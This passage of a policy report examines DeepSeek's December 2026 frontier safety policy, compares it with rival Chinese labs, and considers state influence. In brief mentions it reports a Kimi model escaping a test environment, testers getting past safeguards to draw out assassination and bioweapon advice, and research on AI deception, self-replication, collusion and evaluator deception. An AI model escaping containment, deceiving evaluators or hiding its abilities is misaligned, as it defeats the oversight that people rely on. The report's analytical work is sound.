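| Risks | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, often loss of control | The same, plus harmful manipulation |
| Thresholds | A description of the harm a model could help cause | A comparison with other models, followed by a red-line analysis at L2 and L3; no numbers |
| Conditions for stopping | Results that would halt a release, or sometimes further development | No weights at L3 without a safety margin; no release if the remaining risk is unacceptable |
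| Security | Protection of the weights against theft | No mention |
| Decision-maker | A named officer, committee or board | An internal ethics committee |
| Publication | A system card with test results | A model card for every general-purpose model and technical reports where appropriate |

Security is the most surprising of these gaps, because DeepSeek now plans for models too dangerous to publish. Stealing the weights of an L3 model would defeat the purpose of withholding them. DeepSeek may cover security in the full policy or in separate rules.

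The common practice on thresholds has weaknesses too, since phrases such as "meaningful help to a novice" leave developers plenty of room for interpretation and few companies commit to a number. DeepSeek's levels are easier to check in one respect, because anyone can compare two downloadable models on the same test. But its red lines are as hard to check as other companies', or harder if it does not publish them.

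What DeepSeek will publish about its results is also uncertain. It promises a model card for every general-purpose release, but a card can consist of benchmark scores and instructions for use. Its technical reports for V3.2 and V4 contained no safety tests. The safety margin at L3 is by definition an internal record, so DeepSeek might publish a frontier model's weights without the public learning why it thought this was safe.

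Liu Xiaojie doubts that companies will follow their own rules when safety conflicts with commercial interests. DeepSeek's next flagship model will be an early test. A model card that gives the model's level in each area, names the reference models and reports the results of tests run without guardrails would be good evidence that DeepSeek applies the policy to its releases. If the card contained only performance scores, outsiders would again have to guess whether DeepSeek had run the tests.

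### Whether the state asked for it

No source shows that officials asked DeepSeek for the policy, approved it or saw it in advance, but circumstantial evidence suggests that the company was responding to signals from Beijing.

On 17 July 2026, Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", but he also warned about AI in the same speech, according to The Wire China. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*, China's planning ministry tied the sharing of open models to compliance systems, and a standards body began drafting rules on how developers release them. DeepSeek therefore had reason to expect regulation of open releases, its main way of distributing models. A company in that position may want to write its own rules first, hoping that officials will copy them or leave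 it alone.

Chinese authorities feared that hackers, fraudsters or terrorists would use open models against China, and that people would get around the models' built-in censorship, according to *陸開源AI拓展海外市場 北京憂「數據投毒」等風險*, the Taiwanese United Daily News's summary of a New York Times report. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said that Beijing would never let companies publish models without restriction if the models really had dangerous capabilities such as helping to make new viruses.

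DeepSeek's policy matches the official concern about attacks and loss of control. It does not list politically subversive content among its four risks, although a downloaded model is much harder to censor than an online service. This omission is only weak evidence that officials did not dictate the text. They might have been expected to include the subject, but other Chinese rules already cover political content.

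The ethics committee is a stronger sign of official influence. Trial rules in force since December 2023 require Chinese organisations to set up an ethics review committee of at least seven members if their AI research involves sensitive areas. DeepSeek's committee has a similar name and the same minimum size. The company may have created it to comply with this rule, which applies to many organisations. That would be evidence of ordinary regulation rather than special treatment of a national champion.

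The origin of the risk categories is less clear. *DeepSeek的AI安全红线政策，符合国内的监管要求吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese portal Sina, claims that DeepSeek drew on a risk framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. The article is labelled as AI-generated, so the claim needs to be checked against DeepSeek's text. If the claim is right, Concordia helped write a framework behind the policy and also assessed DeepSeek's model at the company's request, possibly for payment. But the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, names nearly the same four risks and also calls them systemic. DeepSeek could have adopted the categories to satisfy Chinese officials, European regulators or both.

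The policy came three months after Washington and Beijing agreed to hold talks on advanced AI. In October the US government made public its order removing DeepSeek's products from civilian agencies, and China's ministries defended the company. A published safety policy would help Beijing argue that its leading laboratory is responsible, but no source connects the document with the talks. The policy also does little to address the concerns behind the American order, which were data stored in China and vulnerable software.

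Zhidx points to a different trigger, the measures to slow down that OpenAI and Anthropic had both announced on the Tuesday of the same week. Those announcements may explain why the policy got so much attention in China, but they are unlikely to explain the policy itself, because a company could hardly set up a committee, agree on three levels and write a 12-page summary in two days. Concordia's assessment had appeared the week before, so DeepSeek must have been working on systemic risk for some time.

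## Whether state embrace is the cause: comparison with other labs

DeepSeek's safety practice changed several times after Xi's symposium, but conditions also changed for every Chinese AI developer. Models became more capable, the US government grew more hostile and the Chinese government wrote new rules. Comparing DeepSeek with other laboratories can help show whether the state's embrace made the company more secretive, pushed it to do more safety work, let it ignore outside critics or had no effect.

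### How close DeepSeek's rivals are to the state

The most useful comparisons are with Alibaba, Tencent, Moonshot AI and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). Their known ties to the state are these:

| Company | Signs of state favour | Reported controls |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Founder at Xi's symposium; state-backed fund with votes since June 2026 | Company holds some passports; province screens investors; travel approval for selected staff |
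| Alibaba | Founder at the symposium | Travel approval for selected staff |
| Tencent | Founder at the symposium | None reported by name |
| Moonshot AI | No known place at the symposium | Instruction to refuse American capital without clearance |
| Z.ai | No known place at the symposium; grew out of Tsinghua University | None reported by name |

DeepSeek faces the most reported restrictions, but none of its rivals is a true control group. The travel warnings of early 2025 covered the whole industry, and the founders of Alibaba and Tencent attended the same symposium as Liang. If the symposium made every leading developer more cautious, DeepSeek and Alibaba would both have changed, and comparing them would wrongly suggest that the symposium had no effect. The comparison can only show the effect of DeepSeek's closer ties to the state.

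State shareholders are a poor measure of that closeness because they are common in China. In a 2025 history of Chinese AI policy, the Carnegie Endowment counts an average of 238 new government venture capital funds a year between 2013 and 2018. It also notes that state bodies took board seats at some technology companies during the crackdown that began in 2020. DeepSeek stands out because the state-backed fund reportedly kept its votes when the other investors gave theirs up.

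Alibaba is the closest match to DeepSeek. Both companies are based in Hangzhou, under the same provincial government, and both signed the December 2024 safety pledge and built their reputations on open-weight models. But Alibaba is a large listed company with a cloud business to protect, and the state has both favoured and punished it, including with a $2.8 billion fine for monopolistic practices. The companies are also linked to each other, since Tencent owns part of DeepSeek and Singer describes Moonshot as sponsored by Alibaba.

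Other Chinese labs also face hostility from abroad. The Future of Life Institute reports that DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba all face American allegations of supporting the Chinese military, which Z.ai and Alibaba have publicly denied. By July 2026 Beijing was considering tighter control over domestic AI as American companies adopted cheap models from DeepSeek and Moonshot, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in TechNews's *中國醞釀對 DeepSeek 和月之暗面 AI 模型收緊管控* (2026).

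### What the rivals did in late 2026

Between August and December 2026, all five companies disclosed safety measures, most of them aimed at cyberattacks:

| Date | Who | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| August | Z.ai, GLM-5.3 | Security review, and warnings to organisations about flaws in their systems, before release of the weights |
| October | Moonshot, Kimi K3.1 Pro | Deliberate reduction of the model's ability to attack computer systems |
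| 16 October | Commerce ministry | Draft export ban that covers AI tools for cyberattacks |
| Early November | Tencent, Hy4 | Cybersecurity training limited to defence |
| 16 November | Alibaba, Qwen4-Max | Removal of training data meant to improve attacks; extra training against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse |
| 3 December | DeepSeek | Policy on when to withhold weights |

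*Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, a Bloomberg report by Ding and Anderson, describes most of these measures. Fangcun's founder, Li Xiaojian, told Bloomberg that removing attack material from training strikes a good balance between cost and effectiveness, though it cannot eliminate the risk. For open-weight models, it has an advantage over a filter because anyone who downloads the model would have to teach it the missing skills. DeepSeek's list of what it filters from training data, published in September 2025, does not include attack techniques.

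Attack and defence are hard to separate, however, because a model has to find a software flaw before it can fix or exploit it. Alibaba reportedly kept the data for finding and repairing flaws.

The evidence that these measures worked comes from the companies. Alibaba said its internal evaluations had found no sign that Qwen4-Max significantly increased users' ability to carry out dangerous tasks, according to Kiến Thức's *Alibaba phát hành rộng rãi mô hình AI Qwen4-Max*. The press accounts give no scores for those evaluations, and La Opinión's *Alibaba presenta Qwen4-Max, un modelo de IA con nuevas barreras de seguridad* notes that nobody had independently verified the results. DeepSeek's *Nature* supplement, which includes its questions, scores and filter instructions, still discloses more than any of these accounts.

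Alibaba's decision to keep Qwen4-Max's weights private shouldn't count as a safety measure without further evidence either. *The open-source runway* (Jordamøn, 2026) traces the practice to September 2025, when Qwen3-Max became Alibaba's first major model without open weights, and connects it to a target of $100 billion in cloud revenue within five years. Alibaba also plans to release smaller open-weight versions of Qwen4, according to Asianet Newsable's *BABA Stock Edges Lower Overnight*. The risk of misuse will depend more on whether Alibaba removes attack material from these models' training data too, since people will be able to run them without supervision.

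### Why they all moved at about the same time

The commerce ministry's draft is an obvious possible cause. It covers 40 technologies and was still only a proposal a month later, according to Infobae's *Alibaba, Tencent y Moonshot AI quitaron a sus nuevos modelos de IA* (2026). Ding and Anderson write that it would ban the export of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets, and could restrict the use abroad of language models that officials consider "world-leading". A developer with foreign customers therefore had good reason to weaken its models' attack skills and publicise the change.

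The draft cannot explain everything these labs did. Z.ai reviewed GLM-5.3 two months before the draft appeared. Tencent and Alibaba released their models within about a month of the draft. That would have left little time to choose new training data, train a very large model and test it. They may have heard about the draft in advance or made the decision for other reasons. Alibaba's work on chemical and biological misuse also goes beyond the reported terms of the ban.

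Developers had seen many problems with their models by then. In October, the American security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. Moonshot's Kimi K3 had broken out of a test environment at the British government's AI Security Institute, though it did not try to attack other companies. Mint's *As US giants OpenAI and Anthropic warn about risks* reported that Moonshot was conducting a review in September after researchers got its Kimi agents to explain how to carry out assassinations and make biological weapons. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said models would become skilled enough at hacking, and soon at biology, to do real harm.

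This pattern suggests that stronger models, rather than political favour, drove the changes. State pressure probably contributed, but it applied to the whole industry. If being a national champion had brought DeepSeek extra pressure to act on safety, it should have acted before Z.ai and Moonshot, which had less visible political backing. Instead it published its policy more than three months after Z.ai released GLM-5.3 and over a month after Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro. The delay could also mean that DeepSeek felt protected from criticism, but its policy covers more risks than most of its rivals' announcements and may have taken longer to prepare.

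Z.ai had also put its name to a general document before DeepSeek did. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sets out how developers of open-weight models should assess and limit risk. Three of the eight contributors work at Z.ai and the rest at Concordia AI, which DeepSeek paid to assess V4-Pro. They argue that developers should set more cautious triggers for open-weight models because filters and monitoring cannot reduce the risk after release.

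Tse and colleagues' framework relies on red lines, which mark unacceptable outcomes, and yellow lines, which give early warning. Such a red line would stay in place as rivals' models improve, unlike DeepSeek's release levels. But they leave loss of control off their list of risks that open weights make worse, because they see no substantial evidence that open weights worsen it. The framework is also guidance for developers in general, so it is less binding on Z.ai than DeepSeek's policy is on DeepSeek.

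While preparing the framework, Concordia held a workshop in Shanghai with FAR.AI, the American non-profit whose researchers had found V4-Pro's safeguards easy to defeat. Foreign testers and Chinese safety specialists could therefore still meet in China in 2026, whatever the rules on travel abroad. This makes a general clampdown on contact less plausible, though there is no evidence that DeepSeek's staff attended the workshop.

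### The Shanghai AI Laboratory

The best counterexample to the idea that state backing produces secrecy is the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a state-backed research institute that publishes detailed reports on frontier risk. The first, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), appeared in July 2025, five months after the symposium. It assesses recent models in seven areas:

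- cyberattacks
- biological and chemical risks
- persuasion and manipulation
- AI research that runs without adequate human control
- strategic deception, in which a model misleads people to reach a goal
- self-replication
- collusion between AI systems

For each area, the laboratory considers where people use a model, who or what could cause harm, and which of the model's abilities would make the harm possible. It then places the model in a green, yellow or red zone. No model crossed a red line in 2025, and all were in the green zone for cyberattacks and uncontrolled AI research. Most were also green for self-replication and deception, but some reasoning models were yellow.

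The laboratory updated this work in February 2026 with version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. The update covers five areas, which do not include biological and chemical risks. It has harder cyberattack scenarios and tests of whether one language model can persuade another. It also examines "mis-evolution", in which an agent goes wrong as it adds to its own memory and tools. The laboratory both measured these risks and tested ways to reduce them.

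Neither report's abstract names a model, but the DIGITIMES article on DeepSeek's undisclosed tests linked the laboratory's warning about self-replication to updated versions of V3 and R1. The laboratory therefore appears to have tested DeepSeek's models and drawn attention to the results, even though DeepSeek was by then a source of national pride.

These reports are strong evidence that there is no general ban on publishing about frontier risk. They also weaken a narrower version of the secrecy explanation, in which officials object only to results with military value. Cyberattacks are the clearest example of a subject with military value, and the laboratory expanded its public work on them in 2026. A second Chinese institute also publishes on frontier risk. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark from the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance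 and the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

A research institute is an imperfect comparison for a company. Its job is to publish, and it can report a danger in another developer's model without losing customers or delaying its own launch. DeepSeek would face both consequences if it reported the same danger in V4. Officials might also welcome general findings from a public institute but prefer that a company keep quiet about an unreleased model. The 2025 results were reassuring, so they do not show how the state would react to a report that a leading Chinese model had crossed a red line.

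The comparison with other labs is a fair test of what the state permits, but not of what a company would choose. DeepSeek could have published tests like these without breaking any apparent taboo, so its silence in the V3.2 and V4 reports was more likely its own choice than an order. Regulators and investors are reluctant to accept a product that sounds dangerous, and incentives like this would lead a company to stay silent with or without a meeting with Xi.

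The laboratory's work may also have influenced DeepSeek. According to Tse and colleagues, the second version of its framework with Concordia sets red lines for cyberattacks, biological threats, large-scale persuasion and manipulation, and loss of control. DeepSeek chose almost the same four risks for its December 2026 policy, though the European code of practice is another possible source for that list.

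### How DeepSeek scores against others

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades companies from A to F, with F worth nothing and an A worth 4. Seven outside experts assign the grades from evidence that the institute collects. DeepSeek fell from a D in the winter 2025 edition to an F in summer 2026:

| | DeepSeek | Z.ai | Alibaba | xAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall, winter 2025 | D | D | D- | D | D |
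| Overall, summer 2026 | F (0.47) | D- (0.88) | D- (0.87) | F (0.65) | D+ (1.32) |
| Risk assessment | F | F | F | D- | D+ |
| Current harms | D- | C- | C- | F | D- |
| Safety frameworks | F | D- | D- | D | C- |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | F | F | D- | F | D+ |
| Information sharing | D- | D | D | D | D+ |

Anthropic, the highest-scoring company, got a C+ in both editions. The French company Mistral came last with 0.33, just below DeepSeek, so a company can score this low without Chinese state support. xAI's overall grade fell by as much as DeepSeek's, although xAI operates under a very different government. DeepSeek also scored higher than xAI on current harms, where reviewers criticised xAI over reports that its Grok model had produced sexual images of children.

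The fall from D to F is weak evidence of the state's role, because the institute finished collecting evidence before DeepSeek's state-backed investment closed. The institute also let reviewers decide how much weight to give each item and added a new panel member, so a small change could come from the grading. The difference in risk assessment is larger and more consistent, with all three Chinese companies failing and no American company doing so.

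The Future of Life Institute's winter 2025 worksheet on dangerous-capability tests shows the reasons for that difference. R1's entries for biological and chemical risk, cybersecurity, autonomous AI research and scheming all read "Not Mentioned". Alibaba's Qwen3-Max has the same four entries, and Z.ai's GLM-4.6 differs only in a note that Z.ai ran its final safety tests on the version it released. By contrast, xAI had published benchmark results on biology, chemistry and hacking for Grok 4. Meta said it had tested whether Llama 4 could help with weapons but disclosed little about how. Both companies omitted autonomous AI research.

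In a later, much larger count, the research company SemiAnalysis examined 857 releases by nine Chinese developers between 2021 and 15 September 2026 and found published safety results for only 31, or 3.6%. Only nine releases had results published by the day they came out, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. No major Chinese developer had published dangerous-capability tests covering cyberattacks, biology and loss of control for a frontier text model.

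The 3.6% figure probably makes the industry look worse than it is. SemiAnalysis did not apply a flagship model's result to its smaller versions, and 116 of the releases were research models, according to Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026). SemiAnalysis warned against ranking companies by their percentages because companies count and name versions differently. It also gave no comparable figure for American developers. But the finding about frontier models does not depend on version counts, and it applies to the whole Chinese industry.

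These results suggest that DeepSeek's special status had little to do with its omission of these tests. Alibaba and Z.ai omitted the same tests, and so did DeepSeek in its original R1 report, before Liang attended a meeting with Xi. Conditions shared by Chinese developers in these years seem to matter more, perhaps the lack of a legal duty to publish or the habit of following American laboratories that had already tested stronger models. The state shapes some of those conditions, but they also applied to companies it had not singled out.

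DeepSeek still does slightly worse than its Chinese rivals in several areas. The institute's reviewers credited Z.ai and Alibaba with having dedicated safety teams and praised Alibaba for disclosing how often its models misbehave. DeepSeek's closer ties to the state could explain this gap, but so could its size, since Alibaba can draw on a separate security team that serves the whole company.

### Stanford's index and the question of language

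Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index of December 2025 awards one point for each item a company discloses. Its assessors gave DeepSeek credit for listing risks but none for publishing evaluations at release. DeepSeek's scores on the first fifteen items, which concern training data, show that the company also discloses little about subjects other than safety.

DeepSeek earned four of those fifteen points, for explaining where its synthetic data came from and why it made them, and how and why it filters data. It lost points for not naming its main data sources or its web crawler, and it had not answered a question about the crawler on its public code site. Companies have commercial and copyright reasons to keep this information private. Two of the four points rest on the September 2025 user guide, so by this measure the guide made DeepSeek more transparent after the symposium.

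Critics can object, with some justification, that indexes like these reward companies for writing documents in English and joining Western initiatives. Five of the ten information-sharing items in the AI Safety Index concern the G7's reporting process, the European code of practice, the Seoul commitments, a statement against superintelligence, and the institute's own survey. Chinese companies may put their effort into filings with regulators instead. The institute notes that Chinese rules require security assessments before deployment, and a foreign reviewer would not see those files.

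The institute tried to correct for this by giving reviewers a summary of Chinese law. Its panel also included Yi Zeng, the founding dean of the Beijing institute that helped produce *ForesightSafety Bench*. He would presumably have noticed any important Chinese documents that were missing, though he was one of seven reviewers.

A language barrier does not explain DeepSeek's worst grades. Its technical reports are available in English and describe V4's design at length, so translation did not prevent it from including a page of safety tests. A language barrier is a more plausible explanation for its governance grades, because an internal committee might exist without an English web page. DeepSeek revealed its ethics committee in December 2026, confirming that outsiders had been judging its governance on incomplete information.

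### Beijing's own policy on frontier risk

The Chinese government has spoken more openly about catastrophic risks from AI since 2025, but it lets developers decide whether to publish tests. The national safety network launched in February 2025 advises the government, according to Singer and colleagues. It gave a platform to well-connected figures who worry about frontier risk, including Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and the computer scientist Andrew Yao. Later that year, Xi told a study session of the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership body, that AI could bring unprecedented risks.

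Official documents have since become more specific. The September 2026 version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, prepared by a standards committee under the internet regulator, warns that models may acquire permissions or outside resources without approval, deceive evaluators and hide their abilities. These loss-of-control risks are similar to those Fangcun tested for in V4.1-Flash. But SemiAnalysis found that the framework imposes no requirements tied to a model's capabilities. China's binding rules mainly concern applications and their effects on users.

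In November 2026, China's main economic planning agency said it was speeding up new safety standards and ethical guidelines for developers. One of its officials spoke of building security into the development process.

Drafts and voluntary standards can influence companies in China even without penalties. The Future of Life Institute explains that companies often comply early to keep regulators' goodwill, and that officials use voluntary standards to judge compliance with binding rules. The October export draft could therefore have influenced companies within weeks. But the institute's reviewers also criticized DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai alike for deferring completely to official guidance, which they called "complete passivity". A company that waits for instructions may test only for the dangers officials have raised, such as hacking.

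Beijing's policy thus supports the idea that the state pushes companies to do more safety work, at least since the autumn of 2026. For the year and a half before that, Beijing issued warnings but imposed no duty to publish, and DeepSeek's reports on V3.2 and V4 contained no safety results. Pressure may have led to private reports to regulators in that period, but the outside tests of V4 do not suggest that it led to much stronger safeguards.

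### Confidence and control

The Carnegie Endowment offers a broader explanation for the state's behaviour. It argues that Chinese AI policy moves in a cycle. When leaders think China is behind, they loosen control so that companies can grow, and when they feel confident in Chinese technology, they tighten it again. It divides the years since 2017 into four eras:

| Era | Beijing's view of its position | Policy |
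|---|---|---|
| "Go-Go", 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | Heavy investment, little regulation |
| "Crackdown", 2020 to late 2022 | Ahead in fields such as facial recognition, with a strong economy | Fines, investigations, rules on algorithms and deepfakes |
| "Catch-Up", late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind after ChatGPT, with a weak economy | Looser rules |
| "Crossroads", from early 2025 | Confident after R1, but still with a weak economy | Early signs of tighter control |

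The third era shows how the mechanism works. In April 2023 the internet regulator proposed that developers guarantee the truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of all their training data and output, which no developer of a language model could do. Scholars published objections, companies such as Baidu lobbied quietly, and the final rules that July were softer. The export draft of October 2026 could be softened in a similar way, especially if a slow economy makes officials reluctant to block sales abroad.

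Carnegie saw DeepSeek's travel limits, the screening of its investors and a reported order to headhunters not to approach its staff as the first signs of renewed control. It also predicted that Chinese developers, who had enjoyed fairly wide latitude over their frontier safety policies, might now hesitate to depart from unwritten norms set by the party. The travel approval rules and the export draft, both from 2026, fit the prediction of more control.

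Still, four eras make a small sample, and Carnegie judged leaders' confidence partly from the same policies it was trying to explain. American export controls and real cyberattacks could also have led Beijing to tighten its rules in 2026, whatever it thought of its own laboratories. The theory is also hard to test in the current era, because Carnegie expected technological confidence and economic weakness to pull policy in opposite directions.

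Even if the cycle is real, more control does not necessarily mean more safety. In the crackdown era, officials mostly wanted control over what people read and watched. In 2025 their focus shifted to researchers and investors, and the reported measures did not address a dangerous model capability until late 2026. The cycle therefore predicts secrecy about staff and strategic skills as well as pressure to limit certain dangers, and DeepSeek's record shows some of both.

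The meeting with Xi may not have caused what followed. On Carnegie's account, R1's success raised Beijing's confidence in the whole industry. It also made DeepSeek famous, attracted foreign testers and gave rivals a reason to poach its staff. The symposium and the travel limits could both have resulted from that success. Comparing DeepSeek with a Chinese developer that had equally strong models but no political favour would separate the effects of success from those of favour. Moonshot, the closest match, is not known to have attended the symposium, but once its models became strong enough to cause alarm, it too cut their attack capabilities and attracted Beijing's attention.
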